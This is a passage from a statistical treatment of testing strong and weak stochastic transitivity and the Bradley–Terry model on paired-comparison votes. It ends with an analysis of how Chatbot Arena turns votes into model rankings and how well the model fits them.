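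The analyst may also pick the wrong order and reject a true null hypothesis. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 75% and A beats C 80%, which satisfies SST. With 900 votes on A against B, 100 on A against C and 8,100 on B against C, A wins 62% of its contests and B wins 71.5%, because B mostly faces the weakest item. Ranking by win rate therefore puts B first. SST in that order requires B to beat A at least half the time, but B wins only 40% of their 900 contests, so a test that assumes this order decisively rejects SST.

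A more careful method chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Shah and colleagues show that this works well when every favourite's win probability exceeds 1/2 by a fixed margin, but not for SST matrices in general.

### Checking three items at a time

Under strong stochastic transitivity (SST), if B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. Showing a violation therefore requires evidence that B beats C more than half the time and that A beats C less often than it beats B. An analyst runs a one-sided test of each claim and takes the larger p-value as the p-value for the violation. This is valid because at least one of the claims must be false under SST.

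In the 70/70/60 case with 100 votes per pair, B clearly leads C. A's 60% against C and 70% against B differ by 1.48 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.07. There are three such checks for three items, one for each choice of A, so the corrected p-value is three times as large, or 0.21. The constrained fit gave 0.08 on the same data because it combines the evidence from all three pairs.

The correction becomes severe with many items. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 checks, which is 360 for ten items and 485,100 for a hundred. With a hundred items, a single check needs a p-value of about one in ten million. With five votes per pair, the smallest p-value Fisher's exact test can give is 1/252, when A wins all five contests with B and loses all five with C. Detecting a 20-point difference between two win rates near 50% at that threshold would take about 450 votes on each pair.

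Checks on triples are still useful in practice because they need no constrained fit, work with unequal numbers of votes, and identify the items responsible for a violation. They suit data with a few large violations on heavily compared pairs. Holm's correction, which relaxes the cut-off after each rejection, controls the same error rate as multiplying every p-value by the number of checks and is never less powerful.

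If some pairs were never compared, some violations of SST involve no triangle. Suppose nobody compared B with C, but A does better against C than against B, and D does better against B than against C. A's results imply that B is stronger than C, and D's imply the opposite, so no order of B and C satisfies SST. An analyst can test for this with two one-sided tests, as before. If every pair was compared, this check is redundant in principle, because either order of B and C makes one of the two triangles violate SST.

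### A constrained fit with a bootstrap

When there are only a few items, the analyst can compute the isotonic fit for every order and keep the fit with the smallest G². Six items have 720 orders, few enough to fit them all. Eight items have 40,320, and a bootstrap must repeat the whole search for each simulated dataset, so 999 datasets would need about 40 million fits unless the program can rule out most orders early.

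The ordinary bootstrap can reject SST too often here, because the fitted matrix tends to satisfy some inequalities by a wider margin than the true matrix does. In the 70/70/70 case, in half of all datasets, the fit turns only one of the two inequalities into an equality and leaves a margin in the other, although the true matrix has none. Datasets simulated from this fit violate SST too rarely, so the cut-off is too low. For three items and large counts, a nominal 5% test can reject a true null hypothesis up to about 9% of the time.

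*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in a related test with Hong and Li's numerical delta method. This method perturbs the estimate by more than its sampling error, then measures how the distance to the null changes, so inequalities that hold only narrowly are treated as possible equalities. It guarantees the error rate for any true probabilities in Si's null hypothesis, which is a convex set. The set of probabilities satisfying SST is not convex, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over.

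A cautious alternative is to simulate from the fit and from several other SST matrices, including some with narrow gaps closed, and report the largest p-value. In the 70/70/60 example, the fit already makes all three rates equal, so the bootstrap and the chi-bar-square reference agree.

A Bayes factor requires no reference distribution. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2018) describes how to compute one for models defined by inequalities. The method draws probabilities from the prior and the posterior, then divides the share of posterior draws that satisfy the inequalities by the share of prior draws that do. For three items with a uniform prior on the win rates, a quarter of prior draws satisfy SST. With 100 votes per pair and observed rates of 70/70/60, about 2% of posterior draws do, so the data favour the unrestricted model by about 12 to 1.

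The Bayes factor looks much stronger than p ≈ 0.08 because it averages over all SST matrices, most of which give a higher rate for A over C, whereas the p-value is calculated at the SST matrix that is hardest to reject. With three items, the Bayes factor in favour of SST can't exceed 4, and at 70/70/70 it stays near 1.3 on average, however many votes are collected. With five items, only about one prior draw in 40,000 satisfies SST, so estimating the factor by counting draws becomes slow.

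### Pooled votes from people who disagree

The average of SST matrices with different orders can violate SST, and pooling votes from people with different tastes produces such an average. In Si's example from a snack food experiment, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61%. SST requires the last figure to be at least 84%.

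Si shows that four groups of people who never waver could produce all three figures:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit Snacks |
| 23% | Fruit Snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit Snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |

Each voter satisfies SST, so a rejection on pooled votes is not evidence that any individual voter violates it. The rejection still means that no single order describes the pooled win rates.

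Si's test uses a wider null hypothesis, that the pooled rates are a weighted average of the rates of people who each satisfy a condition that is essentially SST. For three options, the only requirement is that the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to between 1 and 2. The snack rates add up to 1.81, so they pass. A cycle in which each option beats the next two thirds of the time adds up to exactly 2 and also passes, even though it violates WST. But if A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 60%, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and no mixture of such people could produce these rates.

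Si applied the test to the snack experiment and to an experiment on judgements of image similarity. In both, differences between people explained the apparent violations well. This explanation fit more of the real data, and less of the randomly generated data, than the rival explanation, in which everyone agrees but some pairs are hard to compare.

### A split-sample test for many items

With a hundred items, a search over all orders is impossible and checks on triples have little power. A test can still combine small violations from many pairs by adapting the likelihood test with split data:

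1. Divide the votes on each pair into two parts.
2. Fit an SST matrix M̂ to the first part.
3. Use the second part to estimate the sum of squared differences between M̂ and the true probabilities.
4. Reject SST if this sum is larger than estimation error would explain.

Step 3 can use the statistic T_F from the likelihood test, with the fitted SST probability M̂_ij in place of F_ij. Each pair therefore again needs at least three votes.

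With only one vote per pair, no test of SST can work. As with Bradley–Terry, the votes have the same distribution whether every contest is 50–50, which satisfies SST, or coin tosses decided every winner in advance, which usually gives a matrix far from SST.

The fitted matrix M̂ must satisfy SST. Then, if the true matrix has a root-mean-square distance of at least ε from every SST matrix, it is also at least ε from M̂, and the squared differences over all n² entries sum to at least n²ε². A more flexible M̂ could be close to the true matrix even when that matrix is far from SST, and the test would miss the violation. The observed win rates are the extreme case, because with enough votes they come close to the true matrix, whatever it is.

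### How accurately an SST matrix can be estimated

The power of this test depends on how close M̂ is to the true matrix when SST holds. Shah and colleagues prove that least squares over all SST matrices has a mean squared error of at most order (log n)²/n with one comparison per pair, and that no method can improve on order 1/n. Bradley–Terry scores also give an error of order 1/n, so allowing the much larger set of SST matrices increases the error rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

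The same approach would not work for testing weak or moderate transitivity. Shah and colleagues prove that for these classes no method has a much smaller worst-case error than one that assumes nothing.

Least squares requires finding the best of n! isotonic fits, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. They analyse a fast alternative, singular value thresholding, which breaks the table of results into components and shrinks or removes the weak ones. Thresholding has a mean squared error of order 1/√n, but its output may violate SST, so it can't serve as M̂. In *Feeling the Bern*, Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) propose a method whose output can serve as M̂. It ranks the items by wins, shuffles a group with nearly equal totals, and computes an isotonic fit in that order. According to Shah and colleagues, its guarantees are similar to those of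 thresholding.

Later methods are more accurate. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) and *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) study the more general problem in which rows and columns may have different unknown orders. Carpentier and Verzelen (2025) review this work in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* and give rates for SST as total squared error, which the table below divides by n². The best known rate for a polynomial-time method is n^(−5/6), up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Moitra came very close to this rate, and *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) reached it with a method that also covers SST.

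The improvement came from using information about many items at once. Earlier methods compared items two at a time, and two items may differ against only a few opponents. The newer methods first find the opponents against which the remaining items seem to differ, then look for a common pattern in those results.

Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method can reach 1/n for every SST matrix. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (2024) shows that a fast method can reach the optimal rate if the win probabilities take only a limited number of values, so any obstacle must come from matrices that vary at many scales.

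### What these rates imply for the test

The split-sample test's requirements follow from the estimation rates. This is a deduction, not a published theorem. Suppose k is fixed and large enough to split. If SST holds, the least-squares fit is wrong by a total of at most order n(log n)² over the n² entries. The random error in step 3 is smaller, of order n. If SST is false by ε, the total is at least n²ε². The test can tell the two apart once n²ε² is a large enough multiple of n(log n)², so it can detect

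ε of order (log n)/√n.

For Bradley–Terry the corresponding threshold at fixed k is 1/√n. Dropping the scores therefore costs at most a factor of log n in the size of the departure a test can detect, if computing time is no object. Fast methods raise the threshold:

| Method of fitting M̂ | Mean squared error | Detectable ε | ε for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares over all orders | 1/n | n^(−1/2) | 10 points |
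| Best known fast method | n^(−5/6) | n^(−5/12) | 15 points |
| Earlier improvement | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/8) | 18 points |
| Ranking by wins, with a shuffle | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 32 points |

The fast methods in the table qualify only if they end with an isotonic fit, so that M̂ satisfies SST. The table leaves out all constants and logarithms, so its last column is useful for comparing methods but not for planning a study. With the logarithm included, the bound for least squares at n = 100 is about 46 points. Every matrix is within 50 points of the one in which all contests are even, which satisfies SST, so the bound guarantees almost nothing at this size.

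In practice the analyst has to set the threshold by simulation. A reasonable procedure is to simulate votes from a range of SST matrices, including the fitted one, one in which all contests are even, and one in which every favourite has the same probability of winning. The analyst then finds the 95th percentile of the statistic under each matrix and uses the largest as the threshold. This protects against false rejections only for the matrices tried and others like them.

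### A lower bound from the hidden matching

The hidden matching that limits tests of Bradley–Terry also limits tests of SST. SST holds when all contests are even, so the null distribution is the same as before. The remaining step is to check that a matrix with n/2 special contests, each with a favourite who wins with probability 1/2 + η, is far from every SST matrix.

An SST matrix can't raise only the special contests above 1/2. Suppose A is the favourite against B and C is the favourite against D, and an SST matrix gives both favourites a win probability above 1/2. If the matrix ranks A above C, then A must do at least as well against D as C does, so A's probability of beating D must also exceed 1/2, although that contest is even in the true matrix. If it ranks C above A, the same argument applies to C against B.

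This gives a lower bound on the distance. Number the n/2 favourites from strongest to weakest in the SST matrix's order. Raising the r-th favourite's special contest by x leaves an error of η − x there and forces an error of at least x in r − 1 even contests. The squared errors add up to at least

(η − x)² + (r − 1)x²,

and the smallest possible value of this is η²(1 − 1/r). Added up over all favourites, the squared distance is at least η² times n/2 minus a term that grows only as log n. With 100 items it is at least 45.5η². The matrix with all contests even, at a squared distance of 50η², is therefore close to the best SST approximation.

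The separation is again of order η/√n, so the earlier argument applies unchanged. It follows, also by deduction, that no test of SST on a complete graph can have a critical threshold below order 1/√(nk). At fixed k, the split-sample test matches this bound up to the factor of log n, so another test could improve on it little except in computing time. The gap may widen as k grows, because the error of an isotonic fit with two-way constraints probably falls only as 1/√k, which would make the smallest ε the split-sample test can detect fall as k^(−1/4).

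### Published limits on testing SST

The closest published result is by Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*. They study algorithms that choose which pair to compare next and stop once they can decide whether SST holds. They require low error probabilities both when SST holds and when it fails, without assuming a minimum separation between the two cases. They prove that any such algorithm needs an infinite expected number of comparisons for some matrices.

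The 70/70/70 case is one of them. SST holds there but fails if the last rate is any lower, such as 69.9. To be reliable in both cases, the algorithm would have to distinguish a 70% coin from coins with probabilities arbitrarily close to 70%, and the number of tosses this takes is unbounded. The same happens for moderate transitivity. Assuming that every contest has a clear favourite doesn't help, because the algorithm must still compare win rates with each other. The assumption does help for WST, which depends only on which side of 1/2 each win probability falls. If every win probability is more than h from 1/2, on the order of n²/h² comparisons are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

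This result is consistent with the split-sample calculation, which assumes a separation of at least ε. But it means an analyst who wants an upper limit on the number of votes must decide in advance which violations are too small to matter.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the null and alternative hypotheses, so rejecting the null hypothesis supports weak stochastic transitivity. It leaves the same task for strong stochastic transitivity to future work.

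## Reading the result and choosing what to do next

### What each result supports

If votes are independent and each pair has one fixed win probability, rejecting the Bradley–Terry model shows that no set of scores reproduces those probabilities. The items may still have a consistent order of strength. Rejecting SST under the same conditions rules out such an order, although the majorities may still agree with a ranking, as in the 70/70/60 case. Failing to reject a model is weak evidence for it unless the test had good power.

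Pooling votes across groups of people or across months can lead a test to reject Bradley–Terry even if the model fits each group or month separately. The analyst should therefore look for the cause of a rejection before replacing the model.

### Finding the cause of a rejection

Each common cause leaves a different pattern in the residuals.

| Cause | Pattern in the residuals | Check |
|---|---|---|
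| Wrong link function F | They depend only on the fitted score gap | Plot them against the gap |
| Cycle | Particular match-ups stand out, whatever their gap | Add up the log-odds around loops |
| Mixed populations | They shrink when each group has its own scores | Fit the groups separately |
| Drift | They change over time, together for all pairs that include the changed item | Fit each period separately |
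| Dependent votes | They are too large but differ from one set of voters to another | Compare two halves of the voters |

Some of these patterns look alike in a table of counts. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B and B to C at odds of 9 to 1, and the other half choose at random. Bradley–Terry holds exactly in each half. The pooled win rates are 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 74.4% for A over C, but the product rule applied to the first two rates gives 84.5% for the third. A single population with a flatter F could produce the same three pooled rates. Telling the two explanations apart requires data on how each person voted. In the mixture, someone who prefers A to B is more likely than average to prefer B to C, whereas in a single population the two votes are unrelated.

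Changes in ability over time can make data appear to violate SST. Suppose A improves during a season while B and C stay equally good. A meets B early and wins 40% of the games, then meets C late and wins 60%. B therefore beats A 60% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, so SST requires B to beat C at least 60% of the time. B and C are even, so the pooled rates violate SST, although scores explained the results perfectly at every moment. Fitting each period separately doesn't help here, because the three pairs don't all meet in either half of the season. The analyst would need a schedule in which they all meet in the same period.

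To tell whether a poor fit reflects a real departure from the model or dependence among each person's votes, the analyst can split the voters at random into two halves, fit Bradley–Terry to each half and compare each pair's residuals. If the departure is real, a pair's residuals tend to have the same sign in both halves. Dependence alone makes the residuals larger but leaves them unrelated across the halves, because no voter is in both.

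With three items, there is only one degree of freedom, so you cannot tell from the counts whether F is wrong or one match-up is odd. Telling these apart requires enough items for several pairs to have similar score gaps.

### The size of the misfit

No real dataset follows Bradley–Terry exactly, so with enough votes a test will reject the model even when the misfit is too small to matter. The p-value depends on both the size of the misfit and the amount of data. An estimate of the separation ε measures the size of the misfit, and its interval shows how precisely the data determine it.

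Pearson's X² provides a simple estimate. When contests are close to even, misfit raises it above its degrees of freedom by about 4kε² for each of the E compared pairs, so

ε² ≈ (X² − degrees of freedom) / (4kE),

with zero in place of a negative value. A 95% interval contains every ε for which the observed X² would not fall in the top or bottom 2.5% of its noncentral chi-square distribution. Here are two imaginary studies of 50 items:

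| | 1,000 votes per pair | 5 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| X², on 1,176 degrees of freedom | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| p-value | below 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| Estimated ε | 0.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 95% interval | 0.5 to 0.8 points | 0 to 7.3 points |

The large study decisively rejects Bradley–Terry, even though the model's fitted win rates there are typically wrong by less than one percentage point. The model isn't rejected in the small study, but its misfit there could still be seven points. For accurate win rates, the large study's fit is therefore the better choice despite the rejection. In the 70/70/70 case with 100 votes per pair, the estimated misfit is six points, with an interval from about one to eleven.

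ε is an average over pairs, so it can hide a large local error. In the large study, a single contest that was wrong by 24 points would give the same X² as a small misfit everywhere. It makes sense to report the largest residuals along with ε. The interval also assumes independent votes, and dependence would shift it upwards.

If the analyst decides in advance how much misfit is tolerable, the interval can provide positive evidence for the model. With a tolerance of one point, the large study shows that Bradley–Terry is close enough. No test could show that the model holds exactly, because there are matrices outside the model arbitrarily close to every Bradley–Terry matrix.

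### Toyoda's test of weak stochastic transitivity

WST needs no tolerance because a matrix can satisfy it by a margin. In Toyoda's test, the null hypothesis is that WST fails, so a rejection is evidence that the majorities agree with a ranking.

For three items i, j and l, consider the win rates around the loop: i over j, j over l and l over i. WST fails if all three true probabilities are at least 1/2, or all three are at most 1/2, unless all of them equal 1/2. To fit the loop in which all three are at least 1/2, the analyst raises every observed rate below 1/2 to exactly 1/2 and leaves the others alone. Changing a rate r to 1/2 costs

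D(r) = 2k [ r log(2r) + (1 − r) log(2(1 − r)) ],

which is the G² statistic for testing whether that contest is even. The loop in the opposite direction requires lowering every rate above 1/2. Each triple's value is the smaller of the two total costs, and the test statistic is the smallest value over all triples:

T_WST = min over triples of min( Σ D(r) for rates below 1/2, Σ D(r) for rates above 1/2 ).

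The test rejects at the 5% level when T_WST exceeds about 4.23. The cut-offs for 10% and 1% are 2.95 and 7.29.

In the 70/70/70 case with 100 votes per pair, the rates around the loop are 70%, 70% and 30%. Raising the 30% to 50% gives a statistic of 16.5, and lowering both 70% rates to 50% gives 32.9. T_WST is the smaller of the two, 16.5, so p is about 0.0001. In the 70/70/60 case, the smallest statistic comes from raising C's 40% against A to 50%. T_WST is then 4.03 and p ≈ 0.056, so 100 votes per pair are not quite enough to verify WST. In the 60/60/40 case, the rates already form a cycle, so T_WST is zero.

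The cut-off comes from the null case in which wrong rejections are most likely, where two of the three contests are even and the third item always beats the first. A cycle then occurs only if both even contests go the right way. Each observed rate is on the wrong side of 1/2 half the time, and its contribution to the test statistic then follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom. The statistic is therefore zero with probability 1/4, and otherwise follows a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom (probability 1/2) or 2 (probability 1/4).

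### Why the cut-off does not depend on the number of items

The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even though a hundred items form 161,700 triples. If WST fails, at least one triple violates it. T_WST can't exceed that triple's value, so a wrong rejection requires that triple to look clearly transitive. Toyoda proves that, for any number of votes per pair, the worst-case probability of a wrong rejection is exactly the same with any number of items as with three. The chi-square mixture is still an approximation for large counts, but the number of items may grow at any rate relative to k.

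Adding items makes a total misfit to Bradley–Terry easier to detect, but it makes WST harder to verify because every triple must look transitive. Let Δ be the smallest number such that changing each win probability by at most Δ can produce a matrix that violates WST. Toyoda proves that the probability of failing to confirm WST when it holds goes to zero if kΔ² grows faster than log n. Whether a weaker condition would be enough is unknown.

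If every favourite wins 60% of the time, verifying weak stochastic transitivity (WST) with 80% power takes roughly 210 votes per pair for three items and roughly 600 for fifteen. Verification is still possible when two items are equally good, as long as each other item clearly beats both or clearly loses to both. Three nearly equal items are an obstacle because a small change in their win probabilities could create a cycle.

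Toyoda ran 2,000 simulations of each setting with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 votes per pair. In the hardest null case, the error rate stayed close to 5% throughout. When three of the items formed a 60/60/40 cycle, the test never gave a false positive for WST. Power generally rose with k and with the favourites' margin, which was 5, 10 or 15 points. The theory assumes that every pair has the same number of votes, and unequal or missing comparisons remain an open problem.

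### Sequential tests and contests that are close to even

Haddenhorst and colleagues proposed a test of WST for votes that arrive one at a time. The version that Toyoda used for comparison declares a winner for a pair once one item leads by enough votes. If the declared winners form a cycle, the procedure stops without verifying WST. If no result in the undecided pairs could create a cycle, it declares that WST holds. It can therefore stop before deciding every pair. For example, if A beats both B and C, either result between B and C is consistent with a ranking.

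The error guarantee holds only if every p_ij differs from 1/2 by more than a known distance h. A smaller h requires a larger lead. With h = 0.04 and an error rate of 5%, the lead must be about 23 votes for three items and 48 for fifteen.

The guarantee fails when a contest is exactly even, because after enough votes one item will build up any given lead by chance. In the hardest null case, the procedure would eventually pick random winners for the two even contests. Three of the four possible results contain no cycle, so its error rate would approach 75%. In Toyoda's simulations, the error rate did rise with the number of votes and went far above 5%. With the 60/60/40 cycle, where every contest is ten points from even, the sequential procedure made no errors either.

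The sequential test generally had more power than the likelihood-ratio test when favourites won 55% of the time, perhaps because h was close to the true margin. At 65%, the likelihood-ratio test reached high power with fewer votes, especially for fifteen items. An analyst who can rule out near-ties has good reason to use the sequential test, which can also choose the next pair to compare. Haddenhorst and colleagues show that this active version needs an expected number of comparisons within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. If some items may be equally good, as on most leaderboards, the likelihood-ratio test is safer.

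Verifying WST does not verify SST or Bradley–Terry. With 1,000 votes per pair at 70/70/60, T_WST is about 40, which is overwhelming evidence for the order A, B, C. Yet SST is false, and the Bradley–Terry win rates are off by ten points. In the 70/70/70 case with 100 votes per pair, the analyst can reject Bradley–Terry, verify WST and find no evidence against SST. The order A, B, C is then safe to publish, but win rates calculated from the score gaps would be wrong.

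### What a false Bradley–Terry fit still estimates

Okahara and colleagues point out that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, its maximum likelihood fit still converges, as votes accumulate, to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much worse a model's probabilities predict outcomes than the true probabilities do. It weights each pair by its number of comparisons, so the closest model depends partly on which pairs are compared most often.

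In the 70/70/70 case with equal numbers of votes, the fit is wrong by six percentage points on every pair. If A–B and B–C have ten times as many votes as A–C, the fit is wrong by one point on those two pairs and by 13 on A–C, even though the win probabilities are the same. Large residuals therefore tend to appear where votes are scarce, so they are a poor guide to which pair is unusual. Okahara and colleagues object to measuring intransitivity as a displacement from a fitted Bradley–Terry model for the same reason.

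A balanced schedule gives the scores a clearer meaning. If the data are winning margins and every pair meets equally often, least squares recovers exactly the part of the margins that score differences can explain. This holds only approximately for wins and losses. In the 70/70/70 case, averaging the log-odds puts A 0.565 above B, while maximum likelihood gives 0.576.

Under a balanced schedule, the maximum-likelihood ranking orders items by total wins, so it is also the Borda ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) points out that the two rankings may differ when the numbers of comparisons are unequal.

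Makur and Singh's result that a departure of order 1/√n can reverse the Borda order is about their spectral ranking. That ranking can disagree with Borda even on a complete, balanced schedule.

Ranking methods can disagree even with only three items. Suppose A beats B 45% of the time and C 90% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. A's average win rate is 67.5% and B's is 65%, so Borda and maximum likelihood rank A first. The stationary probabilities are 0.448 for A and 0.455 for B, so the spectral method ranks B first. The random walk spends little time at C, so A's large advantage over C counts for less than B's narrow advantage over A.

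Makur and Singh express the general condition in terms of deviations from the win rates that the stationary probabilities imply. Two items swap places when the difference between their average deviations is larger than the difference between their average win rates. They construct matrices in which this happens even though the separation shrinks as 1/√n. In those matrices, the expected numbers of opponents that the two items would beat differ by a constant, so their average win rates differ only by order 1/n. With 100 items and a constant of 1, the difference is one percentage point. A small misfit can therefore reverse close neighbours in the ranking, but the result doesn't show that every misfit of this size will do so, or that a clearly better item will fall below a clearly worse one.

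### Choosing a replacement

If the interval for ε excludes all misfit large enough to matter, it is usually best to keep Bradley–Terry and report the interval. Otherwise, the remedy depends on the cause of the misfit.

**Another link function** is suitable when the residuals vary with the score gap. Switching from the logistic to the Gaussian curve adds no parameters but rarely changes much. Estimating the share of votes that people cast at random is more useful. It adds one parameter and would reproduce the 70/70/74.4 rates exactly, with half the votes random. But with three items this leaves no degrees of freedom, so the analyst couldn't test the new model. Each item still has a score, but a given score gap no longer implies the same odds as under Bradley–Terry.

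**Separate scores** for each group or period are suitable when the data come from a mixed population or the scores drift over time. With G groups, the model has (G − 1)(n − 1) more parameters than one with a single set of scores, and each group needs its own connected comparison graph. This produces several rankings, which is awkward if a leaderboard must show only one, but averaging the scores would hide the disagreement between groups or periods.

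**Covariates** can explain cycles only if they describe pairs. An attribute of a single item, such as a player's age, adds a fixed amount to that item's score, so the log-odds are still a difference between two scores. Okahara and colleagues therefore use attributes of the match-up that change sign when the two items swap places. Bakshi and colleagues' multipliers for related language models also describe pairs. Each covariate adds only one parameter, but the data must include measurements of it. A pair covariate can also explain part of the hierarchy, so the remaining scores no longer measure an item's whole strength.

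**An SST fit** suits data that have a consistent order but no workable F. It gives an order and a table of win probabilities but no scores. With many items, the methods that are fast enough to use need more data than Bradley–Terry does. An SST fit is also much less informative about pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, while SST implies only that the rate is at least 70%.

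### Models that allow cycles

A real cycle calls for a model without transitivity. The blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, gives each item an attack vector a_i and a defence vector b_i. In the simplest version each is a single number, and the log-odds that i beats j are

a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

If every item has a defence of 1, this model is Bradley–Terry with scores a_i. If the points (a_i, b_i) for three items are evenly spaced around a circle, the items form a rock–paper–scissors cycle in which the favourite has the same odds of winning each contest. Longer vectors allow more complicated patterns. According to Lee and Chen, fitting this model is slow and may not reach the best solution.

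Lee and Chen instead estimate the whole matrix of log-odds and limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This limit favours matrices that a few strong patterns can nearly explain, but it also allows many weak patterns. The fitting problem is convex, so any solution their algorithm converges to is the best possible. They report that their method performs better than Bradley–Terry on data with cycles and is robust where transitivity largely holds. Their two real examples are StarCraft II and professional tennis.

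A model that allows cycles needs more data to estimate win probabilities accurately. For a fixed limit and a fixed maximum number of votes per pair, the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities falls as one over the square root of the average number of opponents per item. Lee and Chen prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. Halving the error takes about four times as many opponents, compared with about twice as many for Bradley–Terry scores when that model is true. On a small dataset, a model with cycles can therefore predict worse than a Bradley–Terry model, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. Held-out log loss is the natural way to choose between them.

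Okahara and colleagues keep the scores and add a separate cyclic part with (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free parameters, the same number as the omnibus test's degrees of freedom. A Bayesian prior shrinks most of them towards zero unless the votes support them. The output includes posterior probabilities that the matrix satisfies SST, moderate transitivity or WST. These probabilities are easier to interpret than several p-values, but with few votes per pair they depend heavily on the prior. For data with cycles, the method can also report an ordered list of blocks of items, or a graph that shows only the pairs with a credible favourite. Both control the expected share of wrong claims about which item is better.

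A model with cycles doesn't give a ranking by itself. General preference models, which apply the same idea to training language models, have the same problem. Lee and Chen suggest scoring each item by its average strength against a stated set of opponents, and prove that their method can find the top items if those items are far enough ahead of the rest.

### Average win rates

An average win rate requires no model for the win probabilities, so it remains valid even if the preferences contain cycles or F is wrong. It also needs only a modest amount of data. With 100 items and five independent votes per pair, each item takes part in 495 contests, and its average has a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. An item doesn't have to meet every opponent, as long as the analyst draws its opponents at random from the stated set. If the schedule instead favours some opponents, the analyst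 must reweight the results, and needs a model to estimate the win probability against any opponent the item never meets.

A ranking by average win rate depends on the set of opponents. In the example where A beats B 45% of the time, A has the higher average win rate only because it does better against C. Without C, B comes first. Adding several items that resemble C would widen A's lead, even with no change in A or B. Under Bradley–Terry, by contrast, the order of two items is the same for every set of opponents. The analyst should therefore list the opponents and their weights alongside any ranking by average win rate.

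## Checking the model behind a chatbot leaderboard

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site turns these votes into Bradley–Terry scores. An adaptive sampler chooses which two models to show, favouring pairs whose votes should most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. The fit then divides the weight of each vote by the probability that the sampler chose that pair. The site also computes a confidence interval for each score and shows models as tied when their intervals overlap.

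The site's published method counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues note in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The site's style control feature adds answer length and formatting as covariates. Such settings change over time, so an analyst should look up the ones that applied when the votes were cast.

The weights make every sampled pair count equally, however many votes it has. If every pair had votes, the published order would be the Borda order, as it is under a balanced schedule, even if Bradley–Terry were false. In practice the two orders agree only roughly, because many pairs have no votes. In September 2024 the site had votes on 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs of its 129 models. The site's own likelihood can't be used to test fit, because a weighted vote is not a binomial draw, so a test must use the raw counts.

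### An overall test on Arena votes

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested Bradley–Terry on a public set of 57,477 Arena votes. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, giving 74 − 31 = 43 degrees of freedom. G² was 70.6, and a parametric bootstrap with 2,000 simulated datasets gave p = 0.007.

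The misfit is small. Using this G² instead of X² in the formula for ε gives an ε of about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from about one to three. No triangle of models stood out. The largest ratio of a triangle's log-odds sum to its standard error was 3.0, which is unremarkable among so many triangles.

Two things weaken the rejection. When Xing counted ties as half wins on the same pairs, the p-value rose to 0.06. Also, G² is only 1.64 times its degrees of freedom, and a moderate correlation between votes from the same voter could produce that ratio by itself.

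### The decisiveness test

To find out which win rates are wrong, Bakshi and colleagues looked at pairs for which choice theory predicts a failure. In an example Gerard Debreu published in 1960, a listener chooses between two recordings of the same piece. The recordings differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest, whereas a choice between either recording and a different kind of music is a matter of taste. Language models also come in families of near-copies, and developers care a lot about comparisons within a family, such as a new version against the old one.

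Bakshi and colleagues labeled the models' lineages using public names and documentation. Their log contains 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They replicated the analysis on a smaller 2025 release, with 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The table gives their decisiveness multipliers relative to unrelated pairs. These exclude ties and cover only pairs with at least 50 decisive votes.

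| Kind of pair | Pairs in 2024 | 2024 multiplier (95% interval) | A predicted 60% becomes | 2025 multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 63.5% | 1.23 (0.97 to 2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 62.5% | 1.21 (1.01 to 1.45) |
| Other pairs from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 61.2% | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.34) |

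The 2024 intervals come from resampling whole model families. Resampling pairs or voters gives narrower intervals, but pairs in the same family share models and so aren't independent. The interval for version pairs is the widest because the 17 pairs come from only 12 families. Dropping any one family leaves the version multiplier between 1.34 and 1.43, so the result doesn't depend on any single family.

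The likelihood-ratio statistic is 177.6, or 104 after the correction for overdispersion, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the improvement from lineage. But the multipliers account for only a small part of the total misfit. Pearson's X² exceeds its degrees of freedom by nearly 1,800, about ten times the improvement from lineage. The rest could come from other kinds of misfit, dependence between votes, or both.

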